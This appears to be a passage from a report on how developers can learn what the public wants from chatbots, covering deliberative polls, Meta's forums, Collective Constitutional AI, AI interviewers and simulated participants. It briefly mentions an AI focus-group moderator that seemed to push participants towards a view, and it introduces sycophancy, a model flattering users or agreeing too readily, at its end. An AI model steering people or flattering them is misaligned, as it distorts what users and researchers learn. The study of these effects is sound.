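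Suppose six people rate a chatbot's reply from 1 to 7. Before the discussion their ratings are 2, 3, 5, 5, 6 and 7, and afterwards they are 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6. Subtracting 1 from each rating and dividing by 6 puts the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation falls from 0.283 to 0.136, so homogenization is 0.147. The mean rises from 0.611 to 0.667, and because the group already leaned towards liking the reply, polarization is 0.056.

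If three of the six are graduates who started with 5, 6 and 7, domination is also 0.056, because the group moved in their direction. If the graduates started with 2, 3 and 5, it is −0.056, even though the group's ratings changed in the same way. The measure therefore shows whether the group moved towards or away from its advantaged members' starting view, but not who persuaded whom. The group might have moved towards the graduates because of something a non-graduate said.

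### Results from 21 deliberative polls

Luskin and colleagues applied the measures to 21 deliberative polls, most of them in Britain and the United States, on subjects from crime to health care. The polls involved 5,736 people in 372 small groups. Counting each group once for every issue gives 2,601 group-issue pairs.

Mean homogenization was 0.013 and mean polarization was −0.022. On the example's seven-point scale, the spread would have shrunk by less than a tenth of a point and the mean would have moved about an eighth of a point towards the middle. Mean domination was near zero, between −0.015 and 0.008, whether the researchers defined advantage by sex, education, income or all three together. On average, advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further.

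People did change their opinions, with the average answer moving by 0.203, or more than a point on the seven-point scale. Luskin and colleagues conclude that participants changed their minds mostly by weighing the arguments. They credit the design of the polls, in which people with different views talk together, don't have to reach agreement, and are discouraged from taking shows of hands along the way.

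The results are good evidence that deliberative polls do not regularly produce these three distortions, but weaker evidence that people weighed the arguments well. If a briefing favoured one side, groups that already leaned that way would polarize and groups that leaned the other way would moderate, so the average polarization could still be near zero. Luskin and colleagues accept that nobody can observe what people would think with unlimited time and information, so they have to infer the quality of the discussion from the absence of bad signs. Fishkin, who co-wrote the paper, was also helping to judge a method he invented. The team has made its data public, and sceptics can check the calculations.

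A study with only a few groups can still give a misleading result, even if the average shift over thousands of cases is near zero. Groups converged in 59.5% of the pairs and polarized in 45.4%. If a developer runs two independent groups on one question with these odds, there is a 35% chance that both will converge and a 21% chance that both will polarize. As an invented example, suppose the shifts in group means have a standard deviation of 0.1 around zero. The average over 372 groups will usually be within 0.01 of zero, but the average over two groups will often be off by 0.07, which is 0.4 points on the seven-point scale.

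A group's shift may depend on what its members happen to say. Goyal and colleagues studied the transcripts of a 2021 deliberation in which 617 people in 116 groups discussed American policies such as a wealth tax. They had a language model score each statement 0 if it opposed the proposal, 1 if it was neutral and 2 if it was supportive. Groups whose statements averaged 1.5 moved about 0.8 points further towards the proposal on a 0-to-10 scale than groups whose statements averaged 1. People who had said nothing about a proposal also moved with the rest of their group, but less. This doesn't prove that the statements caused the shifts, because a group that the briefing had already persuaded would also speak more favourably.

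The link was stronger when speakers justified their views, but new ideas made no detectable difference. Goyal and colleagues see this as a sign that people respond to good reasoning. But they measured justification by whether a statement included examples or anecdotes, and a vivid anecdote can persuade people of something false. One frightening story about a child's overdose might change a group's view of the fever-medicine refusal more than the actual overdose rate would.

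### Sunstein's contrary evidence

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is much more pessimistic. In a 2002 article he argued that deliberation polarizes like-minded groups. In 2005 he and two colleagues tested this in Colorado with five groups from Boulder, a liberal city, and five from Colorado Springs, a conservative one. Each group had about six people, who discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Their anonymous answers afterwards were more extreme in nearly every group and more uniform in most, and the liberals and conservatives had moved further apart.

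Sunstein's findings are compatible with the results from the deliberative polls, because his groups were politically alike, had no panel of experts to question, and tried to reach agreement. A deliberative poll avoids all three conditions. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers on deliberation and polarization that found a roughly even split between increases and decreases in polarization, as one would expect if the outcome depends on how the organisers set up the discussion.

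A typical focus group is more like the Colorado groups than a deliberative poll. It is about the same size and has no experts, and its members often resemble one another, although the moderator doesn't press them to agree. If a developer recruits six enthusiastic users of its chatbot, Sunstein's results are the better guide to what will happen when they talk. Recruiting people who disagree about the chatbot would reduce the risk that discussion makes their views more extreme, although some of them might then be less willing to speak.

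### People who only answer twice

Luskin and colleagues compared people's answers before and after deliberation, so some of the change they measured could have happened without any discussion. Goyal and colleagues checked for this in Meta's 2022 forum on harassment in virtual worlds and its 2023 forum on chatbots. Both forums had large control groups, whose members received no briefing and answered the same questions twice. Two of the researchers had also contributed to Stanford University's report on the 2023 forum.

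The control groups converged too. The variance of their answers (the standard deviation squared) fell on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and on 43 of 44 in 2023, typically by 6% or 7%, perhaps because people had thought the questions over by themselves in the meantime. Among participants in the discussions, it fell on 43 of the 71 questions and 40 of the 44. Compared with the controls, the 2022 discussions left people further apart on the typical question, and the 2023 discussions brought them only slightly closer. Without the control groups, it would have looked as if discussion usually brings people together.

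Answering twice may also explain much of the small convergence in the 21 polls. If a group's standard deviation starts at 0.245, which Luskin and colleagues treat as middling, a 6% fall in variance lowers it by about 0.007. That is more than half of the 0.013 drop they found. The comparison is rough because Goyal and colleagues measured the spread across all participants, not within each small group.

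Goyal and colleagues also measured how often people switched order in their ratings of a proposal. When one member of the 2023 control group rated a proposal higher than another member did in the first survey, the same person rated it higher in the second survey about 69% of the time on the typical question, with ties broken at random. Among people who had deliberated, the figure was about 66%. The researchers take the extra reshuffling to suggest that participants reconsidered their opinions and did not merely drift together. The difference appeared on 41 of the 44 questions, so it is unlikely to be chance. But it is small compared with the reshuffling in the control group, where random ratings would have given 50%. Many people's opinions about chatbots are evidently unstable even when nobody tries to change them.

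Developers could mistake this instability for an effect of discussion. German participants in the 2023 forum became more opposed to making chatbots as humanlike as possible without informing the user, by 0.69 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The German control group moved 0.50 points in the same direction, and the difference between the two changes was not statistically significant. Developers who compare ratings before and after a discussion therefore need a control group too. With only a dozen participants and a dozen controls, the comparison would reveal only large effects, so it would be better to pool the results of many groups.

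### What people wanted from chatbots in 2023

For the 2023 forum, the polling firm YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 members of its volunteer panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third said they were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them, and 1,545 joined the discussions. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers by characteristics such as age, sex and education, and describe the results as generalizable to each country's population. But this weighting can't correct for having too many people who are keen to discuss chatbots.

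The table gives the share of participants who supported some of the proposals after deliberation.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations if users know and can delete them | 83% | 81% | 88% | 78% |
| Use past conversations even if users don't know | 30% | 25% | 38% | 34% |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user knows | 63% | 58% | 62% | 52% |
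| Be as humanlike as possible even if the user doesn't know | 24% | 15% | 19% | 19% |
| Be predictable and inoffensive by default | 73% | 66% | 66% | 67% |
| Let an assistant answer in ways, or on topics, that some find offensive | 37% | 33% | 41% | 38% |
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, with no romance | 78% | 78% | 77% | 73% |
| Let informed users do as they like, including romance | 38% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
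| Let users do as they like within the law, informed or not | 64% | 47% | 48% | 42% |

The clearest result is that, in every country, a majority supported chatbots using past conversations and behaving like humans if the user knew, while far fewer did if the user didn't. People were more divided on how to tell users that they were talking to a machine. In the United States, support for a reminder with every reply fell from 34% to 19% over the weekend, while support for occasional reminders rose from 27% to 37%. People may have realised in discussion how annoying constant reminders would be, and a single survey would have missed this change.

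Deliberation did not make the answers consistent. In Brazil, 78% wanted to limit chatbots to friendly companionship, but 64% wanted to let users interact with them in any legal way. At least 42% must have supported both. Some of them may not have thought of romance when they read the second proposal, since support was much lower for the version that mentioned it. A developer who asked only one of these questions would have ended up with a rule that many of the same people would reject if it were worded differently.

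### How far opinions moved

Chang and colleagues compared the participants' changes of opinion with the control group's on 36 questions in each of four countries. Of the 144 differences, 30 were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about seven. The forum therefore changed some opinions, but on most questions the participants' average change was not statistically distinguishable from the control group's.

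The four countries held separate deliberations on the same proposals, which partly tests whether a deliberative poll gives the same answer when repeated. Two changes in opinion were fairly consistent across countries. Compared with the controls, participants in Brazil, Spain and the United States became less supportive of using past conversations without the user's knowledge, and more supportive of using them if users knew and could delete them. The German results were in the same direction but were not significant. No other change was significant in more than two countries.

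Brazilian and German participants moved in opposite directions on one proposal, which would let people use a chatbot to help with a relationship without telling the other person. Compared with the controls, Brazilians became less favourable and Germans became more favourable. National differences might explain this, but the German comparison is less trustworthy than the others because participants and controls there already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 questions before anyone deliberated. The organisers had divided interested people between the two groups in advance, but only about 40% of the Germans invited to deliberate turned up, while 81% of the German controls completed the second survey.

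Some of the apparent changes of mind came from people who had no opinion at first. The share of Germans who agreed that informational chatbots should prioritize predictable answers over edgy ones rose from 63% to 75%, while the share who answered "don't know" fell from 14% to 3% and the share who disagreed barely changed. The forum probably helped many of these people form an opinion. This makes the result more useful as a guide to what informed users might accept, but less useful as a description of what users think now.

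The discussions and the survey gave different impressions of at least one subject, romantic relationships with chatbots. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which helped run the forum, analysed a sample of the discussions and reported that people in Spain and Brazil felt strongly against such relationships. In the final survey, 47% of respondents in Spain and 46% in Brazil opposed letting informed users do as they liked, including in romance, compared with 51% in Germany. A few forceful speakers may have made the Spanish and Brazilian groups sound more hostile than they were. A focus group report based only on what people said would have had no survey to correct that impression.

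### Later forums on AI agents

In October 2024 Meta's community forum moved on to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), nearly 900 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with another 1,033 in a control group. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a brief from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, lists 19 proposals. Participants preferred to actively choose what an agent remembered about them, and wanted it to ask clarifying questions before producing anything. They were less comfortable with agents completing tasks alone if they couldn't see what the agents were doing.

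Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* has a different emphasis. It says that the public in these countries broadly supports "a vision for personalized AI", provided that users have transparency and control, and it connects the findings with the company's hopes for "personal superintelligence". Both summaries are consistent with the survey, but this one would lead readers to expect that users welcome more personalization, while the other would suggest that they worry about losing control. Even when the method is careful, a sponsor can still choose whether to emphasise the public's support or the conditions attached to it.

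In November 2025, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined Meta for the next forum, which had 503 participants from the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants in both countries wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it rather than guessing from their location or language. The STELA groups had also asked that a chatbot make no assumptions about its user. Because the two methods are so different, their agreement on this point is better evidence than either result alone.

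That month Meta also held a forum on AI glasses with 319 Americans. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) found that support for letting the wearer control when the glasses record rose from 73% to 86%, and opposition to glasses that always process their surroundings and automatically select what to capture rose from 55% to 73%. However, many participants made an exception for people with disabilities, who might need the glasses to describe what is around them without asking permission each time. A developer who wrote a rule from the percentages alone would have missed this exception, and might have made the glasses worse for some of the people who need them most.

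The lab also asked participants in the 2023, 2024 and 2025 forums whether AI had a positive effect on their lives. In all ten national samples, more people said yes after deliberating than before. They may have learned about uses of AI they hadn't known, but the organisers also gave them a reason to try it, and the lab's comparison of the ten samples includes no control figures. The change did not carry over to the wider public. The share of American participants who said yes rose from 50% to 54% during the 2023 forum, but a new American sample in 2025 started at 38%. Most Americans had not attended a forum, and the technology had changed since 2023. A deliberative poll can show what people might think of a model after studying it for a weekend, but most people who use the model will not have studied it.

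These forums may have influenced AI products in ways that are hard to see from outside. Meta says it uses the results in product and policy decisions, but its example, a tool for muting people in virtual worlds, came from the 2022 forum, not the forums on AI.

### Voting without talking

Anthropic tried a different way of consulting the public in 2023. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to have about 1,000 people draft a constitution for a chatbot, according to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*. The project, Collective Constitutional AI, used Polis, a website where people read short statements about how an AI should behave and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can also add statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to one another.

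The participants were American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region. They submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes, or fewer than 40 each. Polis groups people by how they vote, and the researchers kept statements with wide support across the groups. They removed duplicates and reworded the rest as instructions for training a model. Under one of the resulting principles, the model should choose the response most accessible to people with disabilities. Roughly half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, as the STELA groups also did.

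Because there was no discussion, nobody could dominate or wear down the others, and a thousand votes measure how common a view is far better than two focus groups can. But the votes don't show why people agreed, or whether they would still agree after hearing an objection. Even if 80% of people vote that an AI should be impartial, they may disagree entirely about what an impartial answer on abortion would be. The communities that the Collective Intelligence Project later consulted had the same difficulty with fairness.

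The researchers went on to train a model on the public's principles, which most people who collect opinions about AI don't do. They compared this model with a similar one trained on Anthropic's constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. When asked about contentious subjects, it tended to recast the matter positively where the other model refused.

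So training a model on principles from the public can change its behaviour without making it noticeably less capable. That result is valuable, but it doesn't show whether the participants would have liked the new behaviour. Someone who voted for impartiality might find a cheerful answer to a contentious question more irritating than a refusal. The researchers could have checked by showing the voters both models' replies. To test reliability, they could also have collected statements and votes from another thousand Americans and compared the resulting constitution with the first.

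## Can AI interviewers or simulated participants replace small groups?

An AI interviewer is a language model that questions people individually, usually by typed chat. It can ask for their reasons, unlike a website that collects only votes. It costs little to run, and a developer can use it to interview thousands of people in the time a moderator would need for a few focus groups.

Researchers normally start by writing a fixed list of main questions. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) built an AI interviewer that asked university students about times they had needed help with their studies. The model checked whether a student had already answered the next question, reworded it to fit what the student had said, and wrote follow-up questions. In larger studies, a model also sorts the transcripts into categories afterwards, so that the researchers can count how many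 people raised each point.

Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 students to this interviewer or to one of two trained but non-expert humans, who used the same guide and chat window. On average, the AI asked 31 questions per interview and got 65% more text than the humans, who asked 14. Coders rated the specificity of the students' answers 3.6 out of 5 in the AI's interviews and 3.8 in the humans'. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points. Having to type put the humans at a disadvantage, since they took 39 seconds to write each question and the AI took three. But the AI was a small model, far weaker than the best available.

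Five of the 20 students who talked to the AI skipped a total of 22 questions, while nobody skipped a question from a human. They may have found the AI's follow-ups repetitive, or felt freer to refuse a machine. If they felt freer, the skipping is partly an advantage, because a skipped question does less harm than an invented answer.

Repeated questions are a common problem with AI interviewers. Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *InterviewPlayground*, tried five AI interviewers on 450 people and found that repeated questions were the most frequent failure in the interviews people rated worst. One participant complained, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question." People who felt uncomfortable tended not to tell the interviewer but reported it in a questionnaire afterwards, so a developer who reads only the transcripts would miss much of this discomfort.

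### What 80,508 Claude users said

Anthropic has used an AI interviewer on the largest scale. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a version of Claude that drafts an interview plan from the researchers' goals and hypotheses. The researchers edit the plan, and Claude then conducts 10- to 15-minute interviews and helps analyse them.

In December 2025 Anthropic invited users of its Claude app to be interviewed, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports the results. The interviewer asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" It also asked people whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and how AI might develop in ways that went against their values. Claude then classified the answers.

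The most common hope, at 18.8%, was to do better and more meaningful work, followed by personal growth or wellbeing (13.7%) and help with managing daily life (13.5%). About 81% said that AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted. Many people first talked about productivity, but shifted their emphasis when the interviewer asked what it would make possible for them. Some who wanted AI to handle their email turned out to want more time with their families. A survey with one question would have missed this. But asking what lies behind a wish also invites nobler answers, since few people will say that their reason is purely practical.

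Unreliability was the most common concern (26.7%), ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%), loss of human autonomy (21.9%) and cognitive atrophy, or losing the ability to think for oneself (16.3%). About 11.7% complained that AI was too restricted and 10.8% that it was too agreeable or permissive. Thousands of people raised each of these opposite complaints, which is strong evidence that both exist. But a developer can't learn from them which replies to change, because the interviewer asked about AI's place in people's lives and not about particular replies.

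Anthropic acknowledges that the participants were active users who had already found Claude worth using, and that asking about hopes before fears may have made their answers more positive. Its later analysis of the same interviews, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), adds that Claude had to infer facts such as people's occupations from passing remarks and may have got some wrong. The measures in that analysis also depend on what people happened to mention, so Anthropic recommends checking them with structured surveys.

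### The same fears in a survey

Anthropic had its own survey from almost the same weeks. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the answers of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, including people who never use AI. YouGov recruited them from its online panel in November and December 2025 and weighted the results to match the population.

| | Interviews | Survey |
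|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | 51,993 Americans |
| How they reported fears | In their own words | By rating a list of 20 harms |
| Worried about jobs | 22.3% | 64% |
| Worried about losing the ability to think for themselves | 16.3% | 56% |

Job loss and cognitive dependency were the two most common fears in the survey, and both were among the top four in the interviews. This agreement is encouraging because the two studies reached different people in different ways. However, the percentages differed greatly.

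Most of the gap probably comes from how the researchers asked. In the survey, people who used AI at work every day were less worried about jobs than people who never used it, but 54% of them were still worried. In the interviews, only 24.6% of North American Claude users raised the subject. Daily users at work are not the same people as Claude users, but the two groups are unlikely to differ by nearly 30 points. The survey gave people a list, which reminds them of fears they would not otherwise mention, and it counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried". Neither percentage is the true share of people who fear for jobs, because that share depends on how much worry counts.

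The survey also asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of the 56% who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who did not worry. Together, these figures imply that roughly a quarter of Americans expect significant disruption, and that more than half of them are not worried about dependency.

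Anthropic concludes that dependency is so far mostly a fear about the future, which fits the finding that people who use AI least worry about it most. But people can badly miss a tool without having lost any ability to think, and those who have lost some of that ability may not notice. Nearly half of the interviewees who worried about atrophy said they had seen it first-hand. Some had seen it in others, as teachers do in their students, and some in themselves, such as a South Korean participant who got excellent grades by memorising AI's answers.

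### Errors that 80,000 interviews leave in place

A sample this large nearly eliminates chance error. If the 80,508 people were a random sample, the margin of error on the 26.7% who worried about unreliability would be about 0.3 percentage points. Private interviews also remove pressure from other participants.

Interviewing more people does not correct the bias caused by who agrees to take part. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users find it condescending, and they are half as likely as other users to accept an interview with it. Only about 11% of the people interviewed will then find it condescending. Interviewing ten times as many people will make the developer more confident in that figure without making it more accurate. People who gave up on the chatbot months ago will not see the invitation.

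Using one model for every interview adds a further risk, because any habit of Claude's can affect all 80,508 conversations in the same direction, while some of the effects of 50 human interviewers' different habits would cancel out. The interviewer was also a version of the product. One participant, describing a friendship that had suffered, told it, "I talked more with you [Claude] then." Someone who sees the interviewer this way may be reluctant to criticise it. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, suggests using them for sensitive subjects such as money and sex, where people may want to look good to a human. That advantage could disappear when the subject is the interviewer itself. Anthropic could test this by randomly assigning some users to a human interviewer or another company's model and comparing how often they complain about Claude.

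Claude also classified the interviews. It found that 26.7% of people worried about unreliability when it counted only answers to the question about concerns, and that 37% discussed unreliability as a harm when it counted the whole interview. Both counts are reasonable, but the ten-point gap between them is over 30 times the margin of error from chance. The gap would remain even if a second coder agreed with Claude, because the two counts use different definitions.

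Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, object that Anthropic did not disclose the instructions or hypotheses behind the follow-up questions. They also argue that an AI interviewer can't reflect on how its own background affects what people tell it, and that it may carry its developer's worldview. Human researchers don't always do this reflection well either, and their interviews are harder to rerun with a different interviewer. But the complaint about disclosure is strong, because without the instructions nobody outside the company can tell how much the questions steered people's answers.

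Interviewing more people doesn't make their descriptions of themselves more reliable. In an earlier trial with 1,250 professionals, 65% said AI's main role in their work was to collaborate with them rather than do tasks for them. Anthropic's records of Claude conversations showed collaboration in only 47% of tasks. The two sets of people differed, and some may have reworked Claude's output after the chat, but people may also prefer to say that they do their own work.

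An AI interviewer is still a plausible substitute for focus groups if a developer wants a list of objections. In the randomised experiment with men in Durham, human interviews and focus groups produced almost the same list of health problems. The main drawback of interviews is the interviewer's time, which matters much less when the interviewer is an AI. A developer who wants to know whether one parent's objection would persuade another still needs a group.

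### AI in the group

A developer could keep the group and replace only the moderator. In *Focus Agent* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a model moderated discussions about screen time in five groups, with 23 people in total. Participants liked having someone to guide the discussion, but complained that the moderator repeated questions, interrupted them, and seemed to push them to say that screens were bad. The researchers advised against using it without a human. They used an early ChatGPT model, and later models follow conversations much better, but that would not necessarily fix the steering, because a more fluent moderator could steer people more effectively without their noticing.

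AI can also join a discussion as a participant. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), 221 students took part in four days of online discussions, some with AI participants and some without. In the human-only discussions, 63% of the students received no reply to anything they wrote, compared with 21% to 27% in the discussions with AI participants. The students' own comments also covered a wider range of ideas when AI took part.

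This could help a developer who wants many suggestions. But it makes the results harder to treat as evidence of what people already thought, because a student may be developing an idea that came from the AI. As with human participants, collecting private answers beforehand would help to separate students' earlier views from ideas they picked up in the discussion.

### Simulated participants

Some researchers replace people with simulated participants, which are language models instructed to answer as a certain kind of person would, such as a 35-year-old nurse with two children. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes promising early work in which models' answers closely matched patterns in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. That accuracy may not extend to questions such as how parents react to a refusal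 that a developer has just drafted, because models have much less text to learn from on such questions than on what Americans think of familiar issues.

Zhang and colleagues compared their five real groups with simulated ones on the same topic. They found 39 different points in the real discussions and 47 in the simulated ones, which covered most of the real groups' points. However, the simulated groups repeated one another more, and after several rounds they stopped producing anything new, while the real groups were still adding points. A researcher who relied on saturation would have stopped there and wrongly concluded that the list was complete.

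More recent work has also found that simulated participants vary too little. Chakraborty and colleagues had models continue real Reddit discussions and measured how similar the comments were in meaning, with higher scores for more similar comments. The average was 0.225 for people and 0.541 for models with no assigned identity. Giving the models identities based on real Reddit users lowered their average to 0.458, which closed only about a quarter of the gap. The simulated comments were also more positive and much less toxic than the real ones, which is a serious bias if a developer wants to know how angry a refusal will make people.

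Simulated groups also agree too readily. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) put 2,788 Americans into 697 groups of four to discuss subjects such as euthanasia and astrology. Participants chatted with each of the other three members in turn, giving their opinions privately before and after. The researchers then gave models each person's background, initial opinion and first post, and had them simulate the rest. The simulated groups converged much more than the real ones. Training models on the human conversations reduced the excess, but their simulated opinions still did not change in the way people's did.

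One reason may be that models are easily persuaded. In the debates between people and chatbots described in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), the chatbots moved about 1.2 points on the rating scale towards the other side, while the effect on the people was about a tenth of that and not statistically significant. Conformity in a simulated focus group would therefore mostly reflect how the model behaves rather than how people do.

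Assigning an identity to a model is also a poor way to consult a minority. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of attempts to validate simulations, cites a study that compared models with 3,200 people from 16 identity groups. The researchers warned that models can misportray such groups and flatten the differences within them. If Bergman and colleagues had asked a model to speak for Southeast Asian Americans, its answers might well have included objections to the stereotypes, but they would have been less likely to include the unusual, personal objections that make a group worth holding.

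Simulations also don't reliably produce the same results. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes an experiment in which different models gave significantly different patterns of answers when assigned the same written identity. A developer who changes the model may therefore collect different opinions from the same simulated participants. Basing each simulated person on a long interview with a real one may help, but that still requires interviewing real people.

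Simulated participants are more useful for testing an interview than for replacing the people in it. Ivey and colleagues tested their five AI interviewers on simulated participants as well as on the 450 real ones. Across 12 measures, such as how many leading questions the interviewers asked, the simulated results correlated with the real ones at 0.86 on average, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Experts also found the simulated participants about as realistic as the real people, but a simulated parent can sound realistic while holding an opinion that hardly any parent shares. The researchers had also given the simulated participants memories based on findings from published interviews, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can predict what people would say about a new topic.

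### Asking a model how models should behave

Simulation has a special problem when the subject is AI behaviour. If a developer has trained its model to treat the fever-medicine refusal as responsible, and then asks the same model to play six parents reading it, the simulated parents may approve because of that training. The developer could then keep the rule, train the next model on it, and get even warmer approval from the next six simulated parents, without any real parent having influenced the rule.

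Using a competitor's model avoids the most direct form of this circularity, but that model learned from much of the same public text, and its developer also had opinions about refusals. The circularity can also arise when a model codes what real people said. If a model has learned that it is always kind to suggest seeing a doctor, it may miss a parent's complaint about the suggestion. Having people code a random sample of the transcripts without seeing the model's labels would help reveal such omissions.

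The problem is less serious when a developer asks a model for arguments. If the model's argument is that the dose is printed on the packet, the developer can check the packet, and the argument is as good as if a person had made it. But the model's remark does not support the claim that even one parent has this objection. The developer can look for the objection among real parents, and one sincere complaint from a parent would be better evidence that anyone holds it than a thousand simulated complaints.

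## What can people reliably say about the character they want in a model?

People in a focus group are good at saying what bothers them about a chatbot's manner and why. The parent who objected when a chatbot refused to give a fever-medicine dose said the refusal sounded like an accusation and that the dose was on the box anyway. If the parent had asked only for a warmer reply, the developer might have added a sympathetic sentence and still withheld the dose.

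Groups can also find meanings that a developer missed. In the history-tutor study, Soni and colleagues had all the MIT students label the same short reply about Thanksgiving, which covered roast turkey, pumpkin pie and the meal the Pilgrims shared with the Wampanoag in 1621. The labels included "factual" and "dry", but also "incomplete" and "racially biased", which a developer who checked only the dates would have missed.

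Both groups in the study complained of "bias", but the Indian professionals mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the students were more concerned with race and culture. In the discussions, one participant thought the tutor should obviously answer "George Washington" when an American pupil asks about the first president, but wanted it to look beyond the West when a pupil asks who invented printing. A small group can provide good evidence that some people hold such views. It is riskier to treat the group's wish for a trait as an instruction for training a model.

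### Traits that everyone wants

Most people want a model to have most good qualities. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed how 1,396 people rated the importance of seven qualities in an AI's replies. On a scale from 0 to 100, the averages were 90 for being helpful and relevant, 89 for being factual, 87 for being well written and 81 for being safe. The lowest was 54, for reflecting the person's own values or culture. A developer learns little from the high scores, since hardly anyone would ask for an unhelpful or inaccurate model.

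Suppose a focus group agrees that a chatbot should be "honest but kind". The moderator then describes a user who plans to leave a job and put $60,000 of savings into a shop selling only scented candles, in a town of 3,000 people. The plan assumes sales of 100 candles a day, or about one a month for every resident. The user asks the chatbot what it thinks.

The chatbot could praise the idea and suggest taking another look at the sales forecast. Or it could start with the calculation about the residents, say the shop would probably lose the savings, and recommend trying a market stall before resigning. Participants who agreed on the words will still disagree about which reply it should write. Some will find the second cruel, while others will think it kinder because losing $60,000 is much worse than having a bad afternoon. Defenders of the first can call it honest because nothing in it is false,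 but a user who loves the plan could easily miss its warning.

The moderator can learn more by changing one fact at a time. For example, the user might have already signed the lease, or might have asked only for help with a logo. If the participants want the blunt reply before the user signs and a gentler one afterwards, the developer has a much more useful rule, that criticism should be plainest while the user can still act on it. That rule is specific enough that another group could disagree with it. The participants in STELA, who wanted a chatbot to be considerate and humble, had the advantage of reacting to particular replies.

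### What people say they value and what they reward

People can also be wrong about why they like something. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers favoured the one on the far right by almost four to one. None of them mentioned its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a choice with a plausible theory of what should have influenced them, so the explanation is correct only if that theory happens to be correct.

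Asking people for their reasons can also change their preferences. In 1991 Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that a consumer magazine's experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who just tasted the jams agreed fairly well with the experts', with an average correlation of 0.55. The average correlation was 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler proposed that people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words, then adjust their opinions to fit them.

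The experts' ranking is an imperfect standard, because a student may really prefer a jam that experts dislike. It is also probably easier to explain why a reply is rude than why a jam is good. But moderators constantly ask for reasons, and the STELA participants wrote theirs down while rating the conversations. A developer could guard against this effect by collecting quick ratings before asking for reasons.

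Chen and colleagues compared people's stated priorities with their ratings of actual replies. After the survey, each person held several conversations. Up to four models answered the person's opening message, and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100, which produced 29,347 ratings of 21 models. The survey had not asked about length, but length had the strongest association with the ratings of any feature the researchers measured. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others was rated about 5.6 points higher. Cautious phrases made almost no difference, although people had rated safety as important. People who gave a quality higher priority also did not reliably give higher ratings to answers that scored higher on the researchers' measure of it.

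This apparent evidence that people don't know what they want is partly a result of how the researchers measured the qualities people asked for. They measured safety by counting caveats, and factual content by counting numbers and capitalised words. When they used other participants' opinions of each model instead, people did tend to give higher ratings to models with the qualities they had prioritised, though the effect was small, usually less than a point on the 100-point scale. People also judged longer answers to be more factual, so someone who sincerely wants more facts may be satisfied by an answer that is only longer. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that higher ratings mean greater accuracy.

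Concrete requests were a better guide than stated priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers after earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, while their ranking of the seven qualities did not predict this. Even so, these requests did little to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A model based on everybody's ratings was right 65.8% of the time, and adding the person's own comments improved this by only 0.13 percentage points. The data come from late 2023, when the typical answer in the study was 57 words long, so people may feel differently about length now that models can write pages. A moderator can still use the finding by asking a participant who wants a "more concise" model which sentences to cut.

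### One conversation and several weeks

People may know what they enjoy in a conversation without knowing how a month of such conversations will affect them. Three recent experiments are relevant here, two of them about sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

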